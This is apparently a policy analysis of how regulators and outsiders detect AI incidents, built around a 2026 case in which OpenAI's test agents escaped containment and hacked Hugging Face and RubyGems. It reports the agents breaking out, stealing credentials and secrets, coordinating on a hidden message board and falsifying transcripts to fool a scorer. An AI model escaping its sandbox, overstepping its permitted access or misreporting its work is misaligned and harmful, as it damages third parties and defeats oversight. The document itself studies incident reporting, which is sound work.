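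According to the disclosure, Hugging Face had reconstructed the intrusion from more than 17,000 recorded actions and concluded that an autonomous AI system had carried out all of it. But the company did not know which model the system used, or even whether it was a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an open-weight model without safeguards.

Whether that counts as first notice depends on how the regulator wants to use it. The disclosure was enough to warn other organisations that an AI system could now break into a technology company without a person directing it, and to justify asking every large provider whether its models might be responsible. It did not give the regulator a particular company to investigate.

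Hugging Face was also an unusually capable victim, with expertise in AI and good logs. It still had trouble analyzing the attack, because the safeguards on the commercial models it tried first could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the work. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own computers, and finished the analysis in hours, when it would normally take days. A hospital with the same intruder might have noticed nothing, or only that some passwords had stopped working.

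### How OpenAI found out

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected OpenAI's own data. Two days later a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to odd behaviour inside its research systems. Responders began shutting down the hacking evaluation that evening, but they had no reason yet to connect it to the breach.

On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's service. It contacted Hugging Face so that the credentials could be cancelled, and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while dealing with the intrusion. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it tried to warn the victim. OpenAI published the news on 21 July.

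In the same exchange, Hugging Face also said its own investigation had found the address of an OpenAI server and the account where the agents stored their files. Neither company has said when Hugging Face found the address, or whether an outsider would have recognised it as OpenAI's. If an outsider could have recognised it, an investigator with Hugging Face's logs could have identified OpenAI as the provider before OpenAI itself knew.

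Without any special powers, a regulator could have collected the technical traces from Hugging Face, such as stolen credentials and server addresses, and asked each large provider to search its records for them. OpenAI made the connection the same day it found the credentials and spoke to Hugging Face about them. If it had received a list of the traces on 17 July, it might have made the connection three days sooner. That would have been too late to protect Hugging Face, but it could have made a difference inside OpenAI, where the agents broke out further on 19 July and read 956 stored secrets.

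### Where the accounts differ

Willison built his timeline from a talk that OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August. It begins in May and lists OpenAI's first contact with Hugging Face under 16 July, while the written report begins in April and gives 17 July. The report came three weeks after the talk and times many events to the minute, so its dates are more reliable.

The two companies also give different dates for the start of the intrusion, but both can be right. OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's systems to 11–13 July. Hugging Face later counted about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July, according to the security firm HiddenLayer. That count includes logs recovered from an outside service that the agents were already using as a launching point on 9 July.

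The accounts of May are harder to reconcile. OpenAI's report gives 26 May as the earliest confirmed date on which agents wrote a file to any outside platform. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found evidence in September that agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and used them to send oddly formatted files to the company's servers from 13 May. He and others who reviewed the files thought the agents were looking for a way in.

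OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the event of 13 May. Its report describes an agent using someone else's credential that day to search for a file, but the researchers thought the probing went beyond this. Two outside experts agreed that the activity matched OpenAI's agents. Most likely, both sides are describing parts of the same episode, and OpenAI's reconstruction in August was incomplete. Neither side found evidence that the probing succeeded or that it formed part of the July intrusion.

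### What outsiders found in public

Others besides Wiedermann-Moeller found traces. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack* that researchers traced a May attack on RubyGems, a public store of code for the Ruby programming language, to OpenAI's agents. The agents had flooded RubyGems with 2,000 packages and tried to steal API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach online services. OpenAI described the agents' tasks as benign.

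Claims Journal reports that OpenAI's staff realised their AI was behind the RubyGems attack only after the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, had found it. The account comes from two people familiar with the matter who spoke to Reuters. Researchers also linked the agents to activity on a dormant German wiki, and HiddenLayer recovered material from public Hugging Face repositories that the agents had used for storage.

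Anyone could read these traces without OpenAI's data or permission, so they are an independent source of evidence, but finding and interpreting them was slow. About four months passed between the probing of 13 May and its discovery in September, and the RubyGems attack took about as long to trace. The researchers also knew from July onwards that OpenAI's agents had escaped, and they knew how those agents behaved. They would have known neither if OpenAI had stayed silent. Tom Hegel of the security firm SentinelOne confirmed the 13 May finding by comparing it with the agents' behaviour. In May, without this knowledge, anyone looking at RubyGems would have seen a strange flood of packages with no obvious owner.

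OpenAI's staff saw forbidden internet access in May, received an alert in June and found a serious compromise in July, yet the evaluations still resumed. Wiedermann-Moeller argues that catching the probing in May could have prevented the larger attack. That may be true, but one more signal inside the company might not have stopped the evaluations either. Someone outside the company, with no deadline to finish the tests, would have been more likely to act on it.

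### What the outside review could check

OpenAI also let three outside researchers examine what its agents had done. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published their findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, on the same day as the company's report. Two of them work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices, took no payment and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts of agents at work.

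They found that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 8 and 13 July, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face could not have supplied these details, because most of the coordination took place on OpenAI's computers.

The review does little to settle who knew what, however. It focused on 7–13 July and did not cover the incidents in May or OpenAI's own investigation. The reviewers had not seen the company's report before it came out. OpenAI could redact anything that was not public, although the reviewers said they had noted in the text every redaction that was important to their conclusions. OpenAI is therefore the only source for the dates of the internal warnings, except for the few that outsiders later checked against public traces.

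Wijk and colleagues also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts evaluated. The changes were small, and the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, not human investigators. Still, a regulator cannot assume that a company's logs are accurate, even if the company is honest. The regulator can check them against the victim's logs.

### Who was first, and by how much

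The lead time for the July intrusion depends on when OpenAI told the authorities. In ARY News' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026), a European Commission official said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed the Commission of their incidents before making them public. OpenAI recognised the connection on 20 July and published on 21 July, so it must have told the Commission on one of those two days.

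| Event | First notice from another source | Provider's report | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| July intrusion, as a warning that some AI system can do this | Hugging Face, 16 July | 20 or 21 July | +4 or +5 days |
| July intrusion, with the provider identified | None before OpenAI | 20 or 21 July | None |
| Use of a Hugging Face credential on 13 May | Wiedermann-Moeller, about 10 September | 26 August | About −15 days |
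| Probing of Hugging Face's servers from 13 May | Wiedermann-Moeller, about 10 September | After his finding | Positive, length unknown |
| RubyGems attack in May | Nightingale Collective, by mid-September | After the group's finding | Positive, length unknown |

Four or five days before the company identified itself, the victim warned the public that such an attack was possible, but nobody had yet named the company. Outsiders reported two of the smaller incidents before the company did, but by then the attacks were about four months old.

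OpenAI reported promptly by the legal standard. It told the Commission within about a day of linking its agents to Hugging Face, well inside the five days that the Code allows for a serious cyber breach. But staff had seen signs of trouble much earlier. Its report came about 55 days after the internal team noticed the message board, 23 days after the June alert and 15 days after responders found the compromised software store. Incident reports from outside OpenAI could not have shortened those intervals much, because nobody outside had seen an incident that they could attribute.

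### Anthropic's three breaches

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic announced that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. Sabin notes that Meta then made its own disclosure. One company's admission may lead others to search their records, although Anthropic and Meta might have come forward anyway.

The Commission and the public both learned of the three breaches from Anthropic. If Anthropic had not disclosed them, the most obvious alternative source would have been the breached organisations. Each would have faced the same difficulty as Hugging Face, probably with less expertise. It might have found an intruder without being able to tell that the intruder was an AI, let alone whose AI it was.

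### How the EU responded

Commission officials said on 31 July that they were in contact with both companies and would see whether to follow up "more formally". Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that in August the Commission used its new enforcement powers for the first time, asking leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, did not name the developers.

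Sources also differ on when the AI Office sent its formal requests. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates the first ones to 24 August, while *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) dates those to OpenAI and Anthropic to October. The AI Office may have sent a general letter in August and more specific ones later, or the press may only have learned in October who had received the August letters. The gap between OpenAI's disclosure and the first formal questions about it was 34 days if the August letters contained those questions, and up to about 80 days if later letters did.

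The German-language report *KI-Angriffe* (2026), from the news agency dpa-AFX, named OpenAI and Anthropic as the recipients on 9 October. The same day, the European Commission convened a special meeting of its scientific panel to discuss incidents in which people had lost control of models. Constantin reports that Virkkunen told the panel the first requests covered three topics. One was security, including whether companies run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of.

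On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, and that these could open that month or be delayed until January. According to Stanciuc's summary, a spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. The AI Act's research exemption remains an obstacle, but people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

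The Commission had asked the companies whether the breaches affected any organisations based in the EU. If victims had been required to tell the AI Office when they suspected that an AI system had attacked them, the Commission would have had part of the answer in July. Such a requirement would work only for victims who noticed the attack.

American authorities were no faster. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in the last week of August, about five weeks after the company's announcement, according to Sabin. Other state attorneys general asked the company to preserve its documents.

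### Lists that collect incidents all year round

A regulator cannot count on every victim publishing a careful account. Several organisations therefore collect incidents continuously, from different places.

The AI Incident Database is a public catalogue run by a non-profit. Anyone can submit a link to a news story or another public account, and editors decide whether it describes a new incident or belongs with an existing one. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 incidents in the database for 2024. The editing makes entries fairly reliable, but an incident appears only after it has become public, someone has submitted it and an editor has reviewed it.

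The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an automated alternative called the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Its software groups and classifies news articles from around the world, separating incidents, where harm has occurred, from hazards, where it could have. The monitor picks up hundreds of events a month and can list one within days of the first article. However, the software sometimes misclassifies articles, for example by listing a commentary as a new event, and it misses events that the press doesn't cover.

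The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, runs a Loss of Control Observatory that searches social media for conversations, posted by users, in which an AI model deceived its user or ignored instructions. A study published in March 2026 found nearly 700 such cases from roughly the previous six months. Most caused little damage, but they are valuable partly because newspapers and reporting laws don't pick up near misses like these. Screenshots can be incomplete or faked, however. The Observatory also sees only what people post, and a company's staff are unlikely to post about a secret model.

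Of the four sources, only mandatory reports can cover events that happen entirely inside a company. They are confidential, so there is no public count of how many the authorities have received. California is due to publish its first anonymised summary from January 2027. That summary may leave out events like the Hugging Face intrusion, because under the state's law a loss of control is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other parts of the definition might apply, but none clearly covers an intrusion that only exposes data and credentials.

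| System | Source | Count | Delay | Main blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Public submissions, mostly of press stories | 233 for 2024 | Publication, then submission and editing | Incidents that nobody publicises; events that editors have not reached |
| OECD monitor | Automated scan of news | Hundreds a month | Days after the first article | Incidents without press coverage; sorting errors |
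| Loss of Control Observatory | Posts by users on social media | Nearly 700 in about six months | Up to several months, if one waits for a published study | Internal models; users who do not post; false or partial screenshots |
| Mandatory reports | Providers | Not public | 2 to 15 days after the provider becomes aware | Near misses; events that the provider misses, misjudges or hides |

None of these would have given a regulator an earlier warning about the Hugging Face intrusion. From 16 July, the two lists based on news could have included it without naming a provider, then added OpenAI's name on 21 July. The Observatory had no users to hear from, because the agents were working on tests and not for customers. OpenAI's own report came on 20 or 21 July. The RubyGems attack was visible in May, but it would not have belonged on a list of AI incidents until someone established that an AI was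 responsible.

These lists are more useful for patterns than for single events. If the Observatory's cases of models evading instructions doubled in a quarter, the regulator would have a reason to ask every provider about it. It would first have to check whether the count rose because more people were using the models, users were posting more, or journalists had become more interested in AI.

### Estimating how many incidents are missing

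Comparing two overlapping lists of incidents can give a rough estimate of how many incidents are missing from both. Biologists estimate fish populations the same way. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then catch a second batch and count how many are marked.

Suppose that one list has 60 incidents from a given year, another has 50, and 15 appear on both. The second list serves as a sample, and the first list caught 15 of its 50 incidents, or 30%. If the first list caught the same share of all incidents, then its 60 entries are 30% of the total:

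N = (n1 × n2) / m = (60 × 50) / 15 = 200

Here n1 and n2 are the lengths of the lists, m is the number of incidents on both, and N is the estimated total. Together the lists contain 60 + 50 − 15 = 95 different incidents, so about 105 of the estimated 200 are missing from both.

With only 15 matches, chance has a large effect on the estimate. A standard version of the formula that corrects for small samples gives 193 instead of 200, with a 95% range of roughly 130 to 260. That range covers only sampling error, and errors from wrong assumptions in the method can be much larger.

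The most important assumption is that the lists are independent, meaning that an incident's presence on one list makes it no more likely to be on the other. Lists of AI incidents break this assumption because they draw on the same newspapers. Suppose there were 400 incidents in the year and the press covered 200 of them. One list includes 30% of the covered incidents, which is 60, and the other includes 25%, which is 50. The expected overlap is 30% of 50, or 15. These are the numbers in the example, so the formula again gives 200. This estimate is correct for the incidents the press covered but omits the other 200.

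Even among covered incidents, the estimate will usually be too low. A dramatic story like the Hugging Face intrusion gets into every list, while a short item in a local paper may get into none. Editors may also copy from each other. If copying raised the overlap from 15 to 25, the estimate would fall to 60 × 50 / 25 = 120, even though the number of incidents was the same.

Other mistakes make the estimate too high. Two lists may describe the same event so differently that nobody matches the entries. A list might even record Hugging Face's disclosure of 16 July and OpenAI's of 21 July as separate incidents. If the regulator recognised only 10 of the 15 matches, it would estimate 300 incidents instead of 200. Lists that specialise in different things, such as American lawsuits and Asian news, also overlap too little, which inflates the estimate. The regulator therefore has to apply one definition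 of an incident to both lists and check the matches by hand.

A better pair of lists would come from people who learn about incidents in different ways. A regulator could compare the mandatory reports from providers with reports from victims, collected through the police, cybersecurity agencies or insurers. If victims had reported 50 incidents involving one company's models, and the company had reported 15 of them, the regulator would know that the company was reporting only about 30% of the incidents that victims noticed, and could ask it about each of the other 35.

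This pair is not perfectly independent either, because both the victim and the company are more likely to notice a large intrusion than a small one. The estimated total would therefore still be too low. The comparison also requires someone to identify the model involved in each victim's report. Hugging Face could not do that alone on 16 July, and most victims would find it harder, so the regulator would need its own investigators to match the traces victims collect with the records providers hold.

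## When do outside researchers and company staff raise the alarm first?

Outside researchers and company staff can warn about a dangerous capability before anyone has used it to do harm, while a victim can only report an attack that has already happened. Researchers and staff also usually know which model is involved, which Hugging Face did not know in July. How early they can warn depends on what they can see.

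An outside researcher can test any model that the public can use. If she gets a model to produce working instructions for a weapon, she can show a regulator how to get the same answer. University engineers exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating in a similar way, by testing ordinary cars on the road. The regulator can easily check such a finding, but the researcher can't start testing before the model is released unless the company gives her early access.

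Watchdog groups work from documents. In February 2026 the Midas Project, an American group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as a high cybersecurity risk, and the group argued that the release lacked safeguards that the company's published safety framework required for such a model. OpenAI told Fortune that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act on their own for long periods.

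Anyone could have made that comparison, because SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and follow them. But reading documents only exposes a company whose documents contradict each other or its visible conduct. If a company left a bad test result out of everything it published, a watchdog would have nothing to compare. An open letter to EU leaders in November, summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, makes a similar complaint about European law. Its signatories say the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, and they want the EU to be able to verify figures for computing power and test results.

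An employee may know about a dangerous capability while the model is still in training and, unlike outside researchers, can warn about a model that never leaves the company. A tip from inside could also solve the circular problem that Kwon and Casper describe, in which a regulator needs facts about an internal model before it has the authority to ask for them. The regulator cannot reproduce what the employee saw, so it has to use the tip to work out which documents to demand.

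### The EU's scientific panel

EU law gives one group of outsiders, the scientific panel, a formal power to raise the alarm. The European Commission appointed the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026 for renewable two-year terms. It says most work in academia and the rest in independent research, civil society or organisations linked to the public sector. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel and Nicolas Moës is vice-chair. The members include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Hjalmar Wijk, one of the three researchers who examined the transcripts of OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face intrusion.

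The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the panel's rules. At least four-fifths of the members must come from the EU, Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein. During their term, members may not work for a provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, and they must publish a declaration of interests. People who used to work at an AI company can join, and one member, Miles Brundage, formerly worked at OpenAI.

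### How a qualified alert works

The panel can send the AI Office a qualified alert on either of two grounds, which the European Commission's *Article 90* sets out. The panel must have "reason to suspect" that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level", or that it meets the conditions for a model with systemic risk. The procedure has five steps:

1. Members decide to prepare an alert. They can do so at any time without being asked, but the Commission pays them only for work that the AI Office has requested.
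2. They gather evidence. If three members ask, the chair may have a hearing organised, and the names of those who took part and the conclusions become public. The panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from the provider.
3. The panel votes. An alert needs a simple majority of all members, which is 31 of 60.
4. The panel sends the alert through a secure interface. It must give a point of contact at the provider, the relevant facts, the reasons for the alert and anything else the panel thinks relevant.
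5. The AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to act or to close the alert. If it asks for more information, the two weeks start only once it has a complete alert.

The AI Office must inform the AI Board, which represents the member states, before it acts. The Commission may then demand documents, evaluate the model or ask the provider to reduce the risk, and three panel members advise it on these measures. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2026) explains that an alert can also lead the Commission to designate the model as a systemic risk. The provider would then have to assess risks and report serious incidents.

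Article 90 does not define "reason to suspect". It presumably means much less than proof, because an alert is supposed to start an investigation. But the risk has to be concrete, and the panel has to identify the provider. A benchmark trend would not be enough, because it does not concern any particular model. Hugging Face's 16 July disclosure would probably not have been enough either, because it named no provider. A researcher who could reproduce a dangerous result on a released model would have a much stronger case.

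The second ground requires no evidence of danger. The panel could report a model trained with less than 10^25 operations if it suspected that the model was as capable as those above the threshold. This ground may be the more useful of the two, because the Commission first has to learn that such a model exists.

The panel will have more trouble with evidence that only the company holds. One-third of the members, or 20 people, must authorise a request for information, and a rapporteur appointed for the task submits it. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate. If it approves the request, only the rapporteur and two contributors may read the provider's answer. The other 57 members would then have to vote on an alert using whatever those three could tell them.

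If the panel needs company documents, the AI Office can take a total of four weeks to make its two decisions, plus the time for the provider's reply and the vote. If public evidence is enough, the process takes only the vote and up to two weeks for the AI Office to respond. Even that could be slower than the five days a signatory of the Code has to report a serious cyber breach. Qualified alerts are therefore unlikely to arrive before the company's own report if the company reports on time. They matter when a company has reported nothing, or when there has been no incident to report.

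### Has the panel issued an alert?

The Commission has not announced any qualified alerts from its scientific panel. Bertuzzi (2025) reported for the news service MLex in July 2025 that the Commission planned to rely on these alerts from August 2025 until August 2026, when it would gain its full investigative powers. But the panel did not exist for the first ten months of that period. The panel's members had been in office for about six weeks when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

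After its special meeting on 9 October, the AI Act's scientific panel contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The companies had to describe every case in which a model had breached containment and what they had since changed. The Commission's account of the panel's work up to 23 November does not mention an alert.

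The panel could have issued an alert without publishing it, because the regulation requires it to publish its members' names, its opinions and the results of its hearings, but not its alerts. An alert would have added little in this case, because the AI Office had heard about the intrusions from the companies and could open an inquiry without one.

The AI Office may also struggle to follow up on alerts quickly. Its AI safety unit has only about 40 people, according to New York Times reporting summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The same people would have to read the companies' reports, pursue the October requests and assess any tips from staff.

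### What European law offers staff

At the end of November 2025, the AI Office opened a channel for insiders, the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. People with a professional connection to a provider can use it to send reports and documents in any EU language, anonymously if they wish. Officials can ask further questions through a secure inbox without learning who the person is, which is useful because a first report seldom contains everything an investigator needs.

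*Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and board members among those who can use the tool. The AI Office should confirm receipt within seven working days, say within 14 whether the case falls within its powers, and report what it has done within three months, or six in exceptional cases. These deadlines apply to replies to the whistleblower, and officials can act sooner if a tip is urgent.

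For the first eight months, EU law did not automatically protect people who used the tool from retaliation, because the Whistleblower Directive has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act only since 2 August 2026. Before then, staff had to rely mainly on the AI Office to keep their names secret, unless their report also involved a subject the directive already covered, such as product safety or privacy.

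Most frontier models come from companies in California. An engineer in San Francisco can write to EU regulators, but a European rule against retaliation probably won't protect her much if her employer fires her. She would need protection under American law.

### Who SB 53 protects

The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes two levels of protection under the law. All employees are protected if they report a violation of the law, but only "covered employees" are protected if they report a catastrophic risk that involves no violation. Covered employees are staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and it is unclear how broadly that definition applies.

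SB 53 may not protect an engineer who trains models but has no safety duties if she reports that a new model can help design a dangerous virus. She may not be a covered employee, and if her company has fully followed its safety framework, there is no violation to report. A colleague on the safety team could report the same discovery with protection.

The law also excludes people employed under contracts from outside California. Legislators removed contractors from the bill before it passed, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Contractors often do testing for AI companies, so the law leaves out some of the people most likely to see a problem.

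Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage. The definition covers developing, storing and using a model as well as deploying it, so an employee does not have to wait for a public release. Smaller dangers do not qualify, and the OpenAI staff who saw agents using a secret message board in May would have had trouble arguing that it threatened more than 50 people.

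The people a covered employee may tell are also limited. Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* lists the state attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors and other covered employees with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include journalists, outside researchers or the European Commission. A company may not use a contract or policy to prevent reports to those on the list, or punish someone for making one.

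Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains that the company must give the employee who made a report monthly updates on its investigation, and must summarise reports for its officers and directors quarterly. A director accused in a report does not get the summary, according to Tech Policy Press' *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*.

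An internal report can help a regulator indirectly. It creates a dated record that somebody told the company about an incident, which makes it harder for the company to argue later that it didn't know. OpenAI's leaders might also have learned about the message board sooner from such a report. But a quarterly summary could easily have arrived after the agents had broken into Hugging Face.

### Proposals in Congress

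No federal law specifically protects AI whistleblowers. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover people who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety, even if the company has broken no law. That would help the engineer in the example above, wherever in the country she worked.

In August 2026, Congress had still not passed a law to protect AI whistleblowers. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), published that month, urged it to expand the current proposals. They point out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks that worry AI researchers involve no illegal act.

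### Why people stay silent

Sayidali and colleagues give the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024. He risked losing nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In an open letter that June, he and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns.

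Retaliation is also hard to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said her objections had nothing to do with the firing and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but the firing may deter colleagues from speaking up either way.

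Outside researchers accept terms of use that commonly forbid bypassing a model's safeguards, but they have to bypass those safeguards to find out what the model can do without them. The provider can close a researcher's account and end the study. Researchers may also fear a lawsuit under American laws against hacking or circumventing copy protection, even if the company would be unlikely to win.

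An outside researcher who finds a dangerous capability may have nowhere to report it. The AI Office's whistleblower tool is for people with a professional link to a provider. The European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool* is open to the public, but it does not accept complaints about Articles 53 to 55 of the AI Act, which set out the duties of general-purpose model providers. The Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) accepts them, but only from businesses that build an AI system on another company's model. Neither complaint channel is anonymous.

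According to an analysis for the California Legislature, SB 53 requires the state to give both developers and the public a way to report critical safety incidents. But a researcher who has only discovered a dangerous capability has no incident to report.

| Channel | Who can use it | What it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| EU whistleblower tool | Staff, contractors, shareholders and others with a professional link to a provider | Breaches of the AI Act |
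| EU complaints tool | Anyone | Complaints about AI systems, but not about the duties of general-purpose model providers |
| EU downstream channel | Businesses that build on another company's model | Complaints about those duties |
| EU qualified alert | The scientific panel, by majority vote | Concrete risks; models that may pose systemic risk |
| California attorney general | Covered employees; other employees if they report a violation | Catastrophic risks; violations of SB 53 |
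| California incident reports | Developers and the public | Critical safety incidents |

An independent academic in Europe who finds a dangerous capability in a released model therefore has no formal channel of her own for reporting it. Her best option may be to persuade members of the scientific panel to take it up. She could also write to the AI Office, but the procedures above don't require it to reply by a set date.

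### Flaw reports and safe harbour

A researcher who finds a security hole in software usually tells the company privately, gives it a fixed period to repair the hole and then publishes. Many companies promise not to sue researchers who follow the rules, and some pay them. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes extending this established practice to general-purpose AI.

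They recommend rules of conduct for researchers and a standard form for reporting flaws, so that the recipient can reproduce the problem and judge how urgent it is. Providers would run disclosure programmes covering a broad range of flaws, with a legal safe harbour, which is a commitment not to take action against researchers who test in good faith and keep to the rules. A shared system would pass each report to everyone it affects. A trick that gets around one model's safeguards often works on others, so telling a single company may leave its competitors exposed.

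A company's promise of safe harbour would remove much of researchers' fear of lawsuits and closed accounts, but it would not stop a prosecutor or another business from taking action. Attackers could also claim to be researchers when caught. Registering tests in advance would make that harder, but it would tell the company who was testing and what they were looking for.

The bigger weakness for a regulator is that reports under such a programme go to the provider first. The provider could fix the flaw and tell no one else. The regulator would learn about it early only if the shared system sent it a copy of each report at the same time.

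### A coordinator for dangerous capabilities

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, proposed a central government coordinator in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024). Developers, researchers and others would report to it when they discovered a dual-use capability, meaning one with both beneficial and harmful uses, such as finding flaws in software. The coordinator would assess the evidence and pass important reports to agencies and companies that could prepare defences.

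A coordinator might send a finding about hacking to the people who protect power grids, and one about viruses to health officials. Both groups could start work even if the provider denied there was a problem. Researchers would no longer have to guess which office to call, and the coordinator might notice that three people had independently reported the same capability in one model.

Many of the reports would be wrong. A model can produce confident instructions for a weapon that would not work, and a researcher without laboratory experience might not notice. If 300 reports arrived each month and each took two hours to check, the work would occupy about four full-time staff, a tenth of the AI Office's safety unit. Detailed checks in biology would take far longer.

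Some reports would also be self-serving. A company might report a rival's model to delay its release, a researcher might exaggerate a finding to attract attention, and an employee might have a grievance against her manager. These reports can still be true, and people with mixed motives often have good information. If the coordinator can reproduce the result, it can set the motive aside. It should be more careful with claims about internal models, which it can't test, and look for documents or a second witness before it accuses anyone.

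The most serious objection is that an accurate report can itself be dangerous if it fully describes how to get a model to do something harmful, such as design a virus. A central collection of such reports would attract spies and criminals. The coordinator could reduce the danger by warning people without telling them the method. Hospitals might need to know that a model can break into a certain kind of software, but only the provider and a few investigators need the prompts that make it do so.

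A company can fix a flaw in a model that runs on its own servers, so publishing the flaw after a few weeks does little damage. With an open-weight model, publishing it could help attackers for as long as people kept using the downloaded copies, so giving defenders advance notice would be even more valuable.

### Did anyone reach an authority first?

No publicly documented case from 2025 or 2026 clearly shows a researcher or an employee alerting an authority to a dangerous AI capability before the company did. Herbosch (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI itself told the AI Office about the Hugging Face intrusion. Outsiders traced the RubyGems attack only months after it happened.

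The Midas Project's accusation is the closest example of outsiders raising the alarm first about a possible breach of the law. It gave California's attorney general a named model, a release date and a specific rule to check. The attorney general's office told Fortune that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. The group learned of the model's high risk rating from OpenAI, so its accusation gave early notice of a possible violation but not of the capability.

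In an older case, staff went directly to an authority. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets. They said the company's agreements illegally discouraged staff from talking to regulators. The complaint did not reveal a dangerous model.

Successful tips may be missing from the public record, because the channels are confidential and a regulator that acts on a tip has good reason to hide its source. The events at OpenAI are more informative, because staff there certainly had something to report from May onwards. The EU's whistleblower tool was open and SB 53 was in force, but there is no public sign that anyone used either. In May, California protected people who reported a danger only if it was potentially catastrophic, and Europe's protection against retaliation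 would not start until August.

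## What can usage data show, and who holds it?

Every use of an AI model leaves records, even if no staff member or researcher speaks up. These records, known as usage telemetry, include the text of requests, the accounts that sent them, bills and network traffic. The provider holds the most revealing ones. Cloud companies, security firms and services that pass requests to models hold others, and some are public.

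Usage data can show a capability only once somebody uses it, so a good test usually reveals the capability sooner. Usage data can still give a warning before an incident report does if it shows an attacker's preparations.

### How a provider searches its own logs

A provider that runs a model on its own servers can record each request and reply, the account, the time and the tools the model used. A new hacking ability might appear as a few accounts that go from asking about known flaws to carrying out complete break-ins. The log records such activity within seconds, but someone still has to find it among millions of messages a day.

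Anthropic built a system called Clio to search for patterns without having staff read people's conversations. As Tamkin, McCain and colleagues explain in *Clio* (2024), it works in five steps:

1. An AI model notes the topic and other attributes of each conversation, leaving out private details.
2. Software converts the topics into lists of numbers and groups the conversations whose numbers are close together.
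3. Clio discards groups that contain too few accounts or conversations.
4. A model writes a title and summary for each remaining group, and a further check removes any that still contain private information.
5. Clio arranges the groups into a hierarchy that analysts can browse.

Running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, so a million would cost about $490. In a test, Clio sorted 19,476 artificial conversations into categories with 94% accuracy.

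For safety investigations, Anthropic drops the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. This is how it found a network of automated accounts producing search-engine spam. No single conversation broke the rules, but many accounts were asking for keywords on the same topic. Anthropic also ran Clio after its October 2024 release of a model that could operate a computer, to look for risks its tests had not anticipated. A regulator could ask for a similar search after every major release.

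Clio detects patterns across many conversations, so it is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. It also excludes some trusted organisations whose contracts bar Anthropic from keeping any of their data. If an attacker splits a job among several companies' models, each company sees only part of it.

A regulator cannot buy these logs and needs the provider to hand them over, whether it asks for them or, in the EU, uses its legal powers to demand them.

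### What providers publish about misuse

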